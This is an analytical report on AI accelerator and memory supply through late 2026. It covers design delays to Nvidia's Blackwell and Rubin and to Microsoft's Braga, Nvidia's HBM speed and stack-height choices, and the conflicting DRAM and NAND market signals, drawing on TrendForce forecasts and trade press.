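A shortage of lasers or memory can delay a chip only if the chip works. Between 2024 and 2026, new accelerators from both Nvidia and Microsoft were late partly because of their design. Nvidia also changed its specifications for later chips, probably in part to suit the memory it could get.

### Blackwell's design flaw

In early August 2024, a reported design error threatened to delay Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators by months, according to heise online's *Blackwell*. Nvidia acknowledged the problem later that month and said it had changed the GPU's mask "to improve production yield" (TechPowerUp). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later said that the chip worked but the flaw had lowered its yield, which was "100% NVIDIA's fault" (HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*). He added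 that a Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chip, all of which had to enter production at the same time.

TSMC found a flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell GPU late in production. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* traces it to the processor die. Huang had told analysts in May that output would increase in Nvidia's third financial quarter. After the fix, Nvidia expected the increase in the fourth quarter, a delay of about three months.

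Nvidia said that to meet demand it had to produce some "low-yielding Blackwell material", which reduced its gross margin. Low yields also use up scarce parts. If the share of good dies fell from 70% to 50% (invented figures), each good die would require 40% more wafer area.

TSMC's packaging lines stayed busy despite the flaw because customers kept buying Nvidia's older Hopper chips. Epoch AI estimates that the lines were almost full in the last quarter of 2024. Without the flaw in Blackwell, the same lines would have produced more computing power, but they had little spare capacity.

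### Microsoft's late accelerator

Braga, Microsoft's next accelerator, was delayed by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025). The account comes from three unnamed people involved in the project. TechSpot reports that OpenAI asked for new features late in development, which made the chip unstable in simulations, and that some teams lost up to a fifth of their members. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell* adds that managers froze the design despite concerns inside the company.

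Microsoft has since deployed Maia 200, which is widely understood to be the finished Braga. In *Maia 200*, Microsoft puts the chip's performance per dollar 30% above that of the newest hardware it already had. Finishing the chip earlier might therefore have saved Microsoft money, but it probably would not have sped up data-centre construction. Microsoft could still buy accelerators from Nvidia, and in late 2025 it already had some it could not plug in. Other chip designers could also use the wafers and memory that Braga would have needed.

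### Blackwell fills the gap left by Rubin

Rubin's delay is a better test because TrendForce published forecasts before and after it. In April 2026, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) cut the forecast for Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments that year from 29% to 22%, but cut the forecast for growth in total shipments of these GPUs only from 26.8% to about 26%. The table converts these percentages into units, with total shipments in 2025 set at 100.

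| Nvidia GPU | Earlier forecast for 2026 | April forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| Blackwell | 77.3 | 89.5 |
| Hopper | 12.7 | 8.8 |
| Total | 126.8 | 126.0 |

Rubin lost about a quarter of its expected shipments, and Hopper shipments also fell because of uncertainty over sales to China. Extra Blackwell shipments made up for almost all of both losses. Nvidia could make the switch because Blackwell uses an older TSMC process and an older type of HBM, so it did not need the parts that were delaying Rubin.

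The April forecast has about 9% less computing power than the earlier one, although the total number of chips is less than 1% lower. The computing estimate leaves out Hopper and uses Nvidia's rating of Rubin at 3.5 times Blackwell's training performance, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

Nvidia's design caused only some of this. TrendForce blamed a change of network chip, higher power consumption, more demanding liquid cooling and the time needed to approve HBM4 memory. Wccftech relays unconfirmed reports that Nvidia also had to replace a heat spreader that warped and an unstable heat-conducting material.

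Delays in 2025 had a similarly small effect. In October, TrendForce (2025) slightly lowered its forecast for that year's growth in AI server shipments, to about 24%, because of American restrictions on Nvidia's H20 and minor delays to its B300 and GB300.

### How long a design takes

Huang announced in late 2025 that Nvidia had the first Rubin samples in its laboratories, and he expected mass production within about a year (Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*). By January 2026 Nvidia had working samples of all the platform's chips and was assembling test systems, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026). Rubin entered full production later that year, somewhat less than a year after the first samples. The design work before the samples usually takes longer, but large companies overlap their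 projects so they can release a new generation every year or two.

It is unclear how much AI tools have shortened that design work. Even if they saved several months, TSMC would still have to make the samples, engineers would still have to test them, and a corrected mask would help only wafers that had not yet reached the step that uses it. Faster design would not create cleanroom space either. The known design delays lasted three to six months or a little more, while Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to need two years to add enough N3 capacity.

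### More designers, the same factories

By 2026, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all had competitive chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* names Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Groq, SambaNova, Huawei and Cambricon among the other designers. SemiAnalysis expected projects for OpenAI and SoftBank to add to HBM demand. Most of the American designers compete for TSMC's wafers and for memory from the same three companies, so a new design may not add to the world's output of accelerators.

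Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" because its allocation of N3 wafers largely determines how many chips each designer can sell. In 2026 it favoured AI customers over phone makers, so AI designers as a group could gain wafers. Once AI chips take nearly all of N3, which Chiam and colleagues expect in 2027, extra wafers for one AI designer will mostly come from another's allocation.

A better chip can even reduce the number of accelerators that can be built, if it needs more memory. AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 288 for Rubin. Rubin uses eight 36-gigabyte stacks, so the MI455X needs 12 stacks of the same size. A supply of 700,000 stacks is enough for 87,500 Rubins but only about 58,000 MI455Xs, a third fewer, though each AMD chip may do more work.

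New designs add more to total supply when they use factories or parts that other accelerators do not. Examples include Tesla's orders at Samsung and chips that use Intel's packaging. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, an accelerator with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, a cheaper memory common in graphics cards. SemiAnalysis says the chip needs neither HBM nor CoWoS. Its memory bandwidth is only 2 terabytes per second, about a tenth of the ordinary Rubin's, so it suits only some kinds of work. As of November 2026, Nvidia's list of Rubin platform products did not include a CPX rack.

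### How Nvidia's speed target made memory scarcer

Nvidia did not originally ask for exceptionally fast memory. Rubin has eight HBM stacks with 2,048 connections each, and its memory bandwidth is

bandwidth = 8 stacks × 2,048 connections × speed per connection ÷ 8 bits per byte.

Each gigabit per second of speed therefore adds about 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The figures in the table come from SemiAnalysis, TrendForce, NVIDIA and a Nexithon Technologies blog article, *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026), which compares old and new specifications. Where a source gives only the speed or the bandwidth, the other comes from the formula.

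| Rubin specification | Speed per connection | Bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement | 6.4 gigabits per second | 13 terabytes per second |
| Industry standard for HBM4 | 8 | 16.4 |
| Upgrade announced in 2025 | 10 | 20.5 |
| Reported requirement for suppliers from the third quarter of 2025 | Over 11 | Over 22.5 |
| Published in early 2026 | About 10.75 | 22 |
| Published in November 2026 | About 9.4 | 19.2 |

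Competition seems to have encouraged the increase. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised Rubin's power limit and memory bandwidth to stop cloud companies from choosing AMD.

TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26* (2026) reports that the new requirement made SK hynix, Samsung and Micron modify their designs and submit new samples, which helped delay mass production until at least the end of March 2026. But TrendForce also says that strong demand for Blackwell led Nvidia to postpone Rubin, which gave the memory makers more time. Nvidia denied that HBM4 had slipped and told Tom's Hardware that production shipments were due in the second half of the year, as planned. Consistent with that statement, Nvidia's main supplier, SK hynix, began mass production and shipments in the third quarter, according to 董.

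There is better evidence that the speed target reduced the supply of usable memory, because Chiam and colleagues reported that memory makers had trouble reaching it at acceptable yields. Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Micron announced high-volume production at more than 11 gigabits per second, but Micron could still have rejected many slower stacks.

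Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of stacks can run at 9.4 gigabits per second but only 60% can run at 11. Nvidia could then build 11,250 GPUs from 100,000 stacks at the lower speed, or 7,500 at the higher one. The faster GPUs would each have 17% more bandwidth, but the slower GPUs would have 28% more in total because there would be more of them. A demanding specification can therefore create a shortage even if memory makers produce as many stacks as before.

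TrendForce (2025) expected that Nvidia might drop the speed increase if it could not get enough memory, or use different grades of memory in different products. Nvidia lowered Rubin's published bandwidth in September 2026. In October it told Wccftech that the earlier figures were preliminary targets and that the new ones reflected "what the system sustains at qualified, volume production". Nvidia's statement confirms that Rubin's memory runs more slowly than planned. Nexithon Technologies cites a TechPowerUp report that Nvidia also lowered its speed target for suppliers from 11.7 to 9.6 gigabits per second.

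Memory suppliers may not be the only reason. An earlier Nvidia datasheet lists a total bandwidth of 260 terabytes per second for the connections between GPUs in a rack, while the November product page lists 216. Those connections do not depend on HBM, so Nvidia may also have had trouble with power, heat or signal quality in its own system.

SK hynix said in October that its HBM4 yields were above plan and that it had raised its target, according to 권 and 박. The yields could reflect better manufacturing or a lower speed requirement, which more stacks would pass.

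AMD addressed the same problem by running its stacks more slowly. The MI455X gets 23.3 terabytes per second from what appear to be 12 stacks, so each connection needs to run at only about 7.6 gigabits per second. AMD can use stacks that are too slow for Nvidia, but it needs 50% more of them per accelerator. Each stack contributes 1.94 terabytes per second to an MI455X and 2.4 to a Rubin. If fewer than 81% of the stacks that are good enough for AMD also meet Nvidia's requirement, AMD's design gets more total bandwidth from the same production.

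### From 12 layers to eight

Nvidia has also looked for ways to use fewer DRAM chips in each stack. In August 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company had asked Samsung and SK hynix for a larger share of eight-layer HBM4 for Rubin. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), Nvidia had planned to use 12-layer HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, the next accelerator, but was also considering eight-layer HBM4E and eight- or 12-layer HBM4. Several cloud companies were also considering using less HBM in their own chips.

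Kwon (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, wrote that Nvidia had tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra, some with 192 or 256 gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia had originally announced up to one terabyte. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia was moving towards eight layers. Moving from 12 layers to eight removes only a third of the memory chips, so a reduction from one terabyte to 256 gigabytes or less must also involve fewer stacks or a different package.

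The evidence for a general change to the current Rubin is weaker. Nvidia's November product page still lists 288 gigabytes of memory for each GPU in its main rack. With today's three-gigabyte chips, that requires eight 12-layer stacks, and the same number of 8-layer stacks would provide only 192 gigabytes. SK hynix said in October that it was shipping 12-layer HBM4 to its main customers on schedule.

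PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that the memory capacity of Nvidia's smaller eight-GPU system fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes and its bandwidth from 176 to 130 terabytes per second. Nexithon Technologies infers that each GPU now has seven memory stacks instead of eight. This is plausible, because seven stacks at Rubin's new speed would give the system 134 terabytes per second, close to the reported figure, but Nvidia has not confirmed it.

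SK hynix's customers wanted more than twice the HBM it could supply. When an analyst asked about the change from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM in October, the company said these customers had to build more accelerators from a limited amount of memory. Using fewer layers gave them more stacks for the same total capacity, Kwon (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배*. SK hynix did not name the customers.

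A thousand Rubins with 12-layer stacks use 96,000 DRAM chips, which would be enough for 1,500 GPUs with eight-layer stacks. Shorter stacks also fail less often. At the invented yields used earlier, 85% for eight-layer stacks and 78% for 12-layer stacks, the 96,000 chips would supply about 1,280 GPUs instead of 785, or 63% more.

A shorter stack has as many connections as a taller one, so the extra stacks also provide 63% more total bandwidth. This helps because a GPU running a model for users often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. However, each GPU holds a third less data, so a very large model has to be spread over more GPUs.

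Buyers also need other parts for the extra accelerators. SK hynix pointed out that more stacks require more base chips and assembly work, and said it had planned for both. TSMC, which makes those base chips, would also have to supply the processor wafers and packaging. Shorter stacks therefore ease the memory shortage partly by increasing demand on TSMC.

Denser chips would reduce the loss of capacity. A 256-gigabyte Rubin Ultra could have eight stacks of eight chips, with four gigabytes on each chip. It would have 89% of Rubin's memory but only two-thirds as many DRAM chips. The saving in wafers could be smaller, because a four-gigabyte chip may be larger than a three-gigabyte one.

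TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50–60% in 2027. The table shows how much Nvidia's choice could matter if shipments grow by 55%, every accelerator in 2026 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, and every accelerator in 2027 has the amount in the left-hand column.

| HBM per accelerator in 2027 | Accelerators in 2027 for every 100 in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1,024 gigabytes | 44 |
| 288 gigabytes | 155 |
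| 256 gigabytes | 174 |
| 192 gigabytes | 233 |

The range is exaggerated, because a one-terabyte accelerator would also have more processing power, and TSMC could not supply enough wafers and packaging for 233. But even cutting each accelerator's memory from 288 to 256 gigabytes would allow 12% more accelerators without new memory factories.

Customers also have other reasons to choose shorter stacks. Wang mentions heat, packaging yields and higher memory prices. TrendForce says that 12-layer HBM4E might not be ready on time, and that Nvidia's main aim for Rubin Ultra is faster memory, while higher GPU shipments are secondary. The shortage is probably an important cause, since TrendForce also expects it to limit HBM production in 2027, but the move to shorter stacks does not show how large the shortage is.

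### Saving other scarce parts

Designers have made similar savings in ordinary DRAM. TrendForce reported in August that cloud companies and server makers had reduced the memory in some servers during the first half of 2026, and that Nvidia would halve the CPU memory in its next Vera Rubin boards. Cutting all 36 CPUs in a rack from 1,536 gigabytes each to 768 would save about 28,000 gigabytes. This would reduce the DRAM manufacturing capacity the rack requires by almost a quarter, allowing for the extra wafer area that HBM takes. Nvidia's product page still lists "up to" the full amount.

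Some design changes get more from a scarce part without reducing the amount used. Nvidia is designing its own version of HBM with a custom base chip, which should provide 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E and use 15% less power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth*.

Raising a chip's power limit can also increase the number of usable chips from each wafer. Transistors vary slightly across a wafer, so some dies need a higher voltage, and therefore more power, to reach the required speed. Nvidia reportedly raised the limit for each Rubin GPU by 500 watts, to 2,300 watts, which Tom's Hardware points out would let more of these dies pass their tests. Nvidia could then sell more GPUs from the same wafers, but a data centre with a fixed electricity supply could run fewer of them at full power.

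## Conflicting signals in the last months of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Chinese cloud companies started ordering less memory, and analysts began predicting that prices would stop rising. But memory makers were still turning customers away.

### TrendForce's November forecasts

On 25 November TrendForce lowered its forecasts of 2027 revenue to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). The main reason was order cuts in China. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* that some Chinese cloud companies began cutting their 2027 orders for server DRAM early in the fourth quarter, except for quantities fixed by long-term agreements. Cuts to orders for server drives followed around the middle of the quarter.

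The table combines these forecasts with the quarterly DRAM price forecasts that TrendForce gave in Seoul a week earlier, as reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The original fourth-quarter NAND forecast comes from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), and the lower one comes from 권.

| TrendForce forecast | DRAM | NAND flash |
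|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2027 | $1,153 billion, up 69% | $419.3 billion, up 29% |
| Contract price, October–December 2026 | Up 10–15% | Up 8–13%, cut from 15–20% |
| January–March 2027 | Up 5–10% | Down 0–5% |
| April–June 2027 | Up 3–8% | Down for all products |
| July–December 2027 | Up 0–5% a quarter, possibly flat | Still falling |

The DRAM prices are for ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expected HBM prices to rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter.

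TrendForce's NAND forecast changed quickly. In July, its *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) forecast that the shortage would ease in the second half of 2027. In early October, TrendForce still expected price rises to speed up for server drives, though for no other kind of memory. By mid-November it thought contract prices could start falling in the second quarter of 2027, and a week later it moved that date to the first quarter.

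Even after the November cut, TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 DRAM and NAND revenue add up to $1.57 trillion. That is 23% more than the just over $1.28 trillion it forecast in May, so it must have raised its forecast a great deal before cutting it. In August, Gartner (2026) expected only $1.08 trillion. These estimates are so far apart that the level of any one of them deserves little weight.

Annual revenue growth is also a poor guide to where prices are going. DRAM prices rose so steeply during 2026 that the year-end price is about 27% above the year's average, based on the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly ranges. If the price stayed at that level throughout 2027 and the industry shipped 22% more DRAM, revenue would still grow by about 55%. TrendForce expects NAND output to grow by 25–30%, about as fast as revenue. The average NAND price in 2027 would then be close to the 2026 average,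 which is roughly a fifth below the price at the end of 2026.

### Falling spot prices

NAND spot prices fell before TrendForce published its new forecasts. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) attributes the fall to weak consumer demand. On 23 November a 512-gigabit NAND chip cost $13.79, down another 3.2% from the previous reading.

DRAM spot prices barely moved. On 27 November an eight-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $42.71, down 0.95% from the previous reading, and a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, down 0.71%. Changes this small could reverse within days, so the price level is more informative. DDR4 cost $5.34 per gigabit and DDR5 cost $3.77, while TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. Open-market buyers were therefore paying about as much for ordinary memory, including the older DDR4, as accelerator designers are expected to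 pay for HBM4, which takes three to four times as much wafer area. Sellers would find it very hard to sustain such prices if memory were in oversupply.

Spot prices usually lead contract prices by one to two quarters, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The drop in NAND spot prices is therefore consistent with TrendForce's forecast that contract prices will fall in early 2027. But an earlier price drop in this shortage did not lead to lower contract prices. In the spring of 2026, shop prices for DDR5 fell sharply in the United States, Europe and China while contract prices held steady. TrendForce, quoted by PC Gamer, called this a "consumer-driven, short-term adjustment". TrendForce was right, as contract prices rose steeply again in the second quarter.

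November was different because large customers had also reduced their orders. Other forecasters have noticed these cuts too, though their forecasts are not all independent evidence. EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026) describes a Chinese broker's revision based partly on the same Chinese cuts.

### DRAM buyers still go short

North American cloud companies quickly bought the server DRAM that Chinese companies had given up. They also ordered more server drives, but not enough to make up for the Chinese cuts. This difference is good evidence that DRAM was still scarce in late 2026 and that NAND was becoming less scarce.

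Smaller buyers were getting less DRAM. In September, Han (2026) reported in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* that module makers had received new supply notices. These companies, such as Taiwan's Team Group, buy DRAM chips and mount them on memory modules for PCs. In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters.

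A drop of that size can't apply to all DRAM, because manufacturers are increasing production. It most likely describes deliveries to module makers and similar customers. Suppose, for illustration, that module makers normally receive 10% of the leading manufacturers' output. If the manufacturers cut those deliveries by 40% and send the memory to their other customers, including server customers, supply to those customers rises by only 4.4%. Small buyers can therefore face severe cuts while total output rises, and those cuts free less memory for AI than you might expect from the percentages.

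PC makers were still buying aggressively in October because they feared tight supplies in 2027. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028.

Slower price rises are not strong evidence against a shortage, because many of the largest customers have contracts that limit price increases. As early as July, DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) cited such agreements with American cloud companies as a reason to expect smaller increases. If half of all sales had fixed prices, for example, an average rise of 12.5% would mean a rise of 25% for the other half. TrendForce's average combines contracted and uncontracted sales, so analysts need separate prices for uncontracted sales to tell whether the market is calming down.

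### How a GPU shortage cuts memory orders

TrendForce attributes the Chinese cuts to a shortage of GPUs, large stocks of memory and slow progress in making money from AI. Because data centres use their parts in fixed proportions, a company that can't get enough GPUs also needs less memory.

Take an invented example in which a cloud company plans to build 1,000 servers, each with eight GPUs and ten drives. It has 3,000 drives in stock, so it needs to order 7,000. If it can get only 4,800 GPUs, it can build 600 servers, which need 6,000 drives, so it orders 3,000. The number of servers has fallen by 40% and the drive order by 57%. A drive maker could easily mistake this for a collapse in demand for AI, although the company would build all 1,000 servers if it had the GPUs.

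The GPU shortage in China comes at least partly from American policy. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) describes a new Commerce Department rule that restricts advanced AI chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Foundries also need permission to deliver controlled chips for Chinese designers. TrendForce thinks these rules could slow the growth of DRAM demand in Asia. But other customers want the wafers and packaging capacity that the restricted chips would have used, so Chinese orders could fall while construction in North America increases.

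The same effect occurred in reverse when better CPU supplies made the memory shortage worse. In July, TrendForce found that a CPU shortage was delaying servers and leaving buyers with unused drives. By October, Evertiq reported that cloud companies and server makers were buying more memory modules because CPU supplies had improved.

The price and availability of GPUs help distinguish these cases. If buyers want less memory because they can't get GPUs, GPU prices should stay high. If they no longer want the servers, demand for GPUs should fall too. François Chollet said that GPU rental prices were rising in November, which supports the first explanation, but rental prices worldwide may not reflect conditions in China.

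Under TrendForce's other two explanations, a company with too much memory will start buying again once it has used some of it, but a company that can't earn enough from AI may build fewer data centres permanently. TrendForce does not say how much each cause contributed, although this matters more for 2027 than the size of the November revision. 金融界's *TrendForce：DRAM仍供不应求 NAND最早明年Q1开始降价* (2026) lists factors that could decide the market's direction, including how fast Chinese companies use up their stocks and changes in the rules for buying GPUs. It also mentions how quickly American authorities approve large data centres after the midterm elections.

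### A lasting change or another cycle

Memory makers say AI has changed their industry for years to come. SK hynix, for instance, says it is effectively sold out through 2029. In *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, Morales (2026) contrasts such statements with TrendForce's expectation that prices will stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028.

On 27 November TrendForce set out two scenarios. In its base case, DRAM remains scarce through 2027, but production keeps growing strongly and growth in server shipments slows in 2028. Contract prices for all DRAM products then start falling in the first quarter of 2028. In its pessimistic case, server makers cut their orders, companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks, and prices of ordinary DRAM start falling in the last quarter of 2027. The scenarios differ by only one quarter on when prices start falling,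 but both differ from Samsung's forecast by about a year.

第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports that companies were already reviewing their production and sales plans for 2027 and 2028, and that DRAM purchasing had slowed slightly. The same outlet reported on 24 November that Goldman Sachs had sharply cut its target prices for Samsung and SK hynix shares, even though the bank thought 2027 might bring the tightest DRAM supply in 15 years. These forecasts are consistent because investors buy shares for profits beyond the next year, and a severe shortage in 2027 and a downturn in 2028 are both plausible.

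The first argument for a lasting change is that the shortage is unusually severe. TelecomLead's *AI Boom to Drive Memory Market to $551.6 bn by 2026* relays TrendForce's view that supply is much more limited than in the boom of 2017–19, when cloud companies were also building quickly. AI models also need more memory as people use them for longer tasks. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) adds that long-term agreements may reduce the industry's price swings, and that analysts increasingly expect margins to settle above the averages of past cycles. TechInsights also reports that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are expected to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Profits that large would also give manufacturers the money and a strong incentive to build too many factories.

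In July TrendForce put the DRAM shortfall in 2026 at only 1% to 2%, though it expected the gap to widen in 2027. Even a shortfall that small helped quadruple prices, because buyers who needed memory had few alternatives. A small fall in demand might therefore be enough to create a surplus and reverse the rise in prices.

Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, could cause such a fall. TrendForce lists a possible change in Nvidia's financial support for them among the reasons for caution. Kim Yong-kwan, head of strategy for Samsung's chip business, said in November that neoclouds made up only about 8% of the market and that their money problems were unlikely to threaten the industry. But if they also accounted for 8% of DRAM purchases and cut those purchases by a quarter, demand would fall by 2%, as much as the whole shortfall TrendForce estimated for 2026.

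Lower prices would bring some buyers back, because PC and phone makers have reduced the memory in their products and many people have postponed buying new devices. A surplus of a few per cent would therefore probably push prices down sharply before much memory went unsold. That would hurt memory makers but help data-centre builders.

Stockpiling is the best evidence that this is still a cycle. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that large cloud companies began enlarging their stocks of server DDR5 in the third quarter of 2025, just before prices rose sharply. PC makers were buying ahead a year later, and Chinese cloud companies now say they have too much. Each group added to demand while it was building up stocks, and each can later buy less while it uses them. The total stockpiled is unknown, but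 even a small amount could matter. If customers worldwide added one week's use to their stocks over a year, they would buy about 2% more memory than they used. Demand would fall by that 2% when they stopped adding to stocks, and by another 2% if they used up the extra week's supply over the following year.

Reserved capacity is the best evidence on the other side. Over half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 is under contract, and Chinese companies kept their contracted DRAM orders when they reduced their other orders. But they had little reason to break those contracts, because DRAM prices were still rising and a customer that didn't need its memory could probably have resold it at a profit.

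Contracts also concentrate any fall in demand on uncontracted sales. If customers have contracted for half of all output and need 10% less memory, uncontracted purchases must fall by 20%. Spot prices and the profits of suppliers with few contracts could then swing more than in past cycles, even if the largest companies' average prices swing less.

### Reading the indicators together

Lead times shorten and spot prices fall both when new factories open and when customers cancel orders, so the table combines several indicators. "Rationing" here means that suppliers choose who gets scarce parts, usually favouring customers with contracts.

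| Indicator | Real easing | Rationing | Collapsing demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead times | Shorten gradually for large and small buyers | Steady for buyers with contracts, longer for others | Shorten suddenly as customers cancel |
| Spot prices | Fall towards contract prices | Stay high, or fall only for consumer parts | Fall quickly below contract prices |
| Suppliers' stocks | Recover to normal levels | Stay very low | Rise while shipments fall |
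| Customers' stocks | Steady or falling, because buyers stop hoarding | High at favoured customers, low elsewhere | High, and customers stop buying |
| Suppliers' margins | Slip while shipments grow | High, or level where contracts cap prices | High at first, then fall with shipments |
| Expansion plans | New factories open and fill up | Suppliers speed up projects, often with customers' deposits | Suppliers postpone projects and cancel machines |
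| AI servers completed | Grow faster | Limited by the scarce part | Grow more slowly or fall, with no part missing |

The last row is the most useful for judging construction. If more memory becomes available and companies complete more AI servers, a shortage has eased. If memory becomes plentiful but GPU shortages hold back servers, the constraint has only moved from memory to GPUs. Margins are the least useful, because Micron's forecast for late 2026 would fit any of the three columns.

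By early December 2026, ordinary server DRAM fitted the rationing column best. Contract prices were still rising, module makers could not get enough DRAM, other buyers immediately took what Chinese companies gave up, and SK hynix was speeding up construction. Large stocks at some customers leave some doubt, because they also appear in the last column. The clearest sign of a change would be another group of customers giving up DRAM that nobody else wanted to buy.

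NAND was closer to a glut. Spot prices were falling quickly, Chinese orders had dropped by more than North American orders rose, and TrendForce reported that YMTC, a large Chinese manufacturer, had become more flexible in price negotiations. YMTC had trimmed its expansion plans only slightly, and TrendForce still expected the industry's capital expenditure on NAND to grow by 26.7% in 2027, to $29.9 billion. If that forecast is right, supply will keep growing after prices have started to fall, as it did in earlier downturns.

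Cheaper NAND will save cloud companies money, but it will not add many accelerators, because drives did not limit accelerator production. A Chinese company without GPUs gains nothing from more drives. Supplies of the parts that did limit production, or threatened to, showed few signs of improving. HBM prices were rising faster than ordinary DRAM prices, TSMC expected chip supplies to be tighter in 2027, and lasers and AI-grade MLCCs were still scarce.
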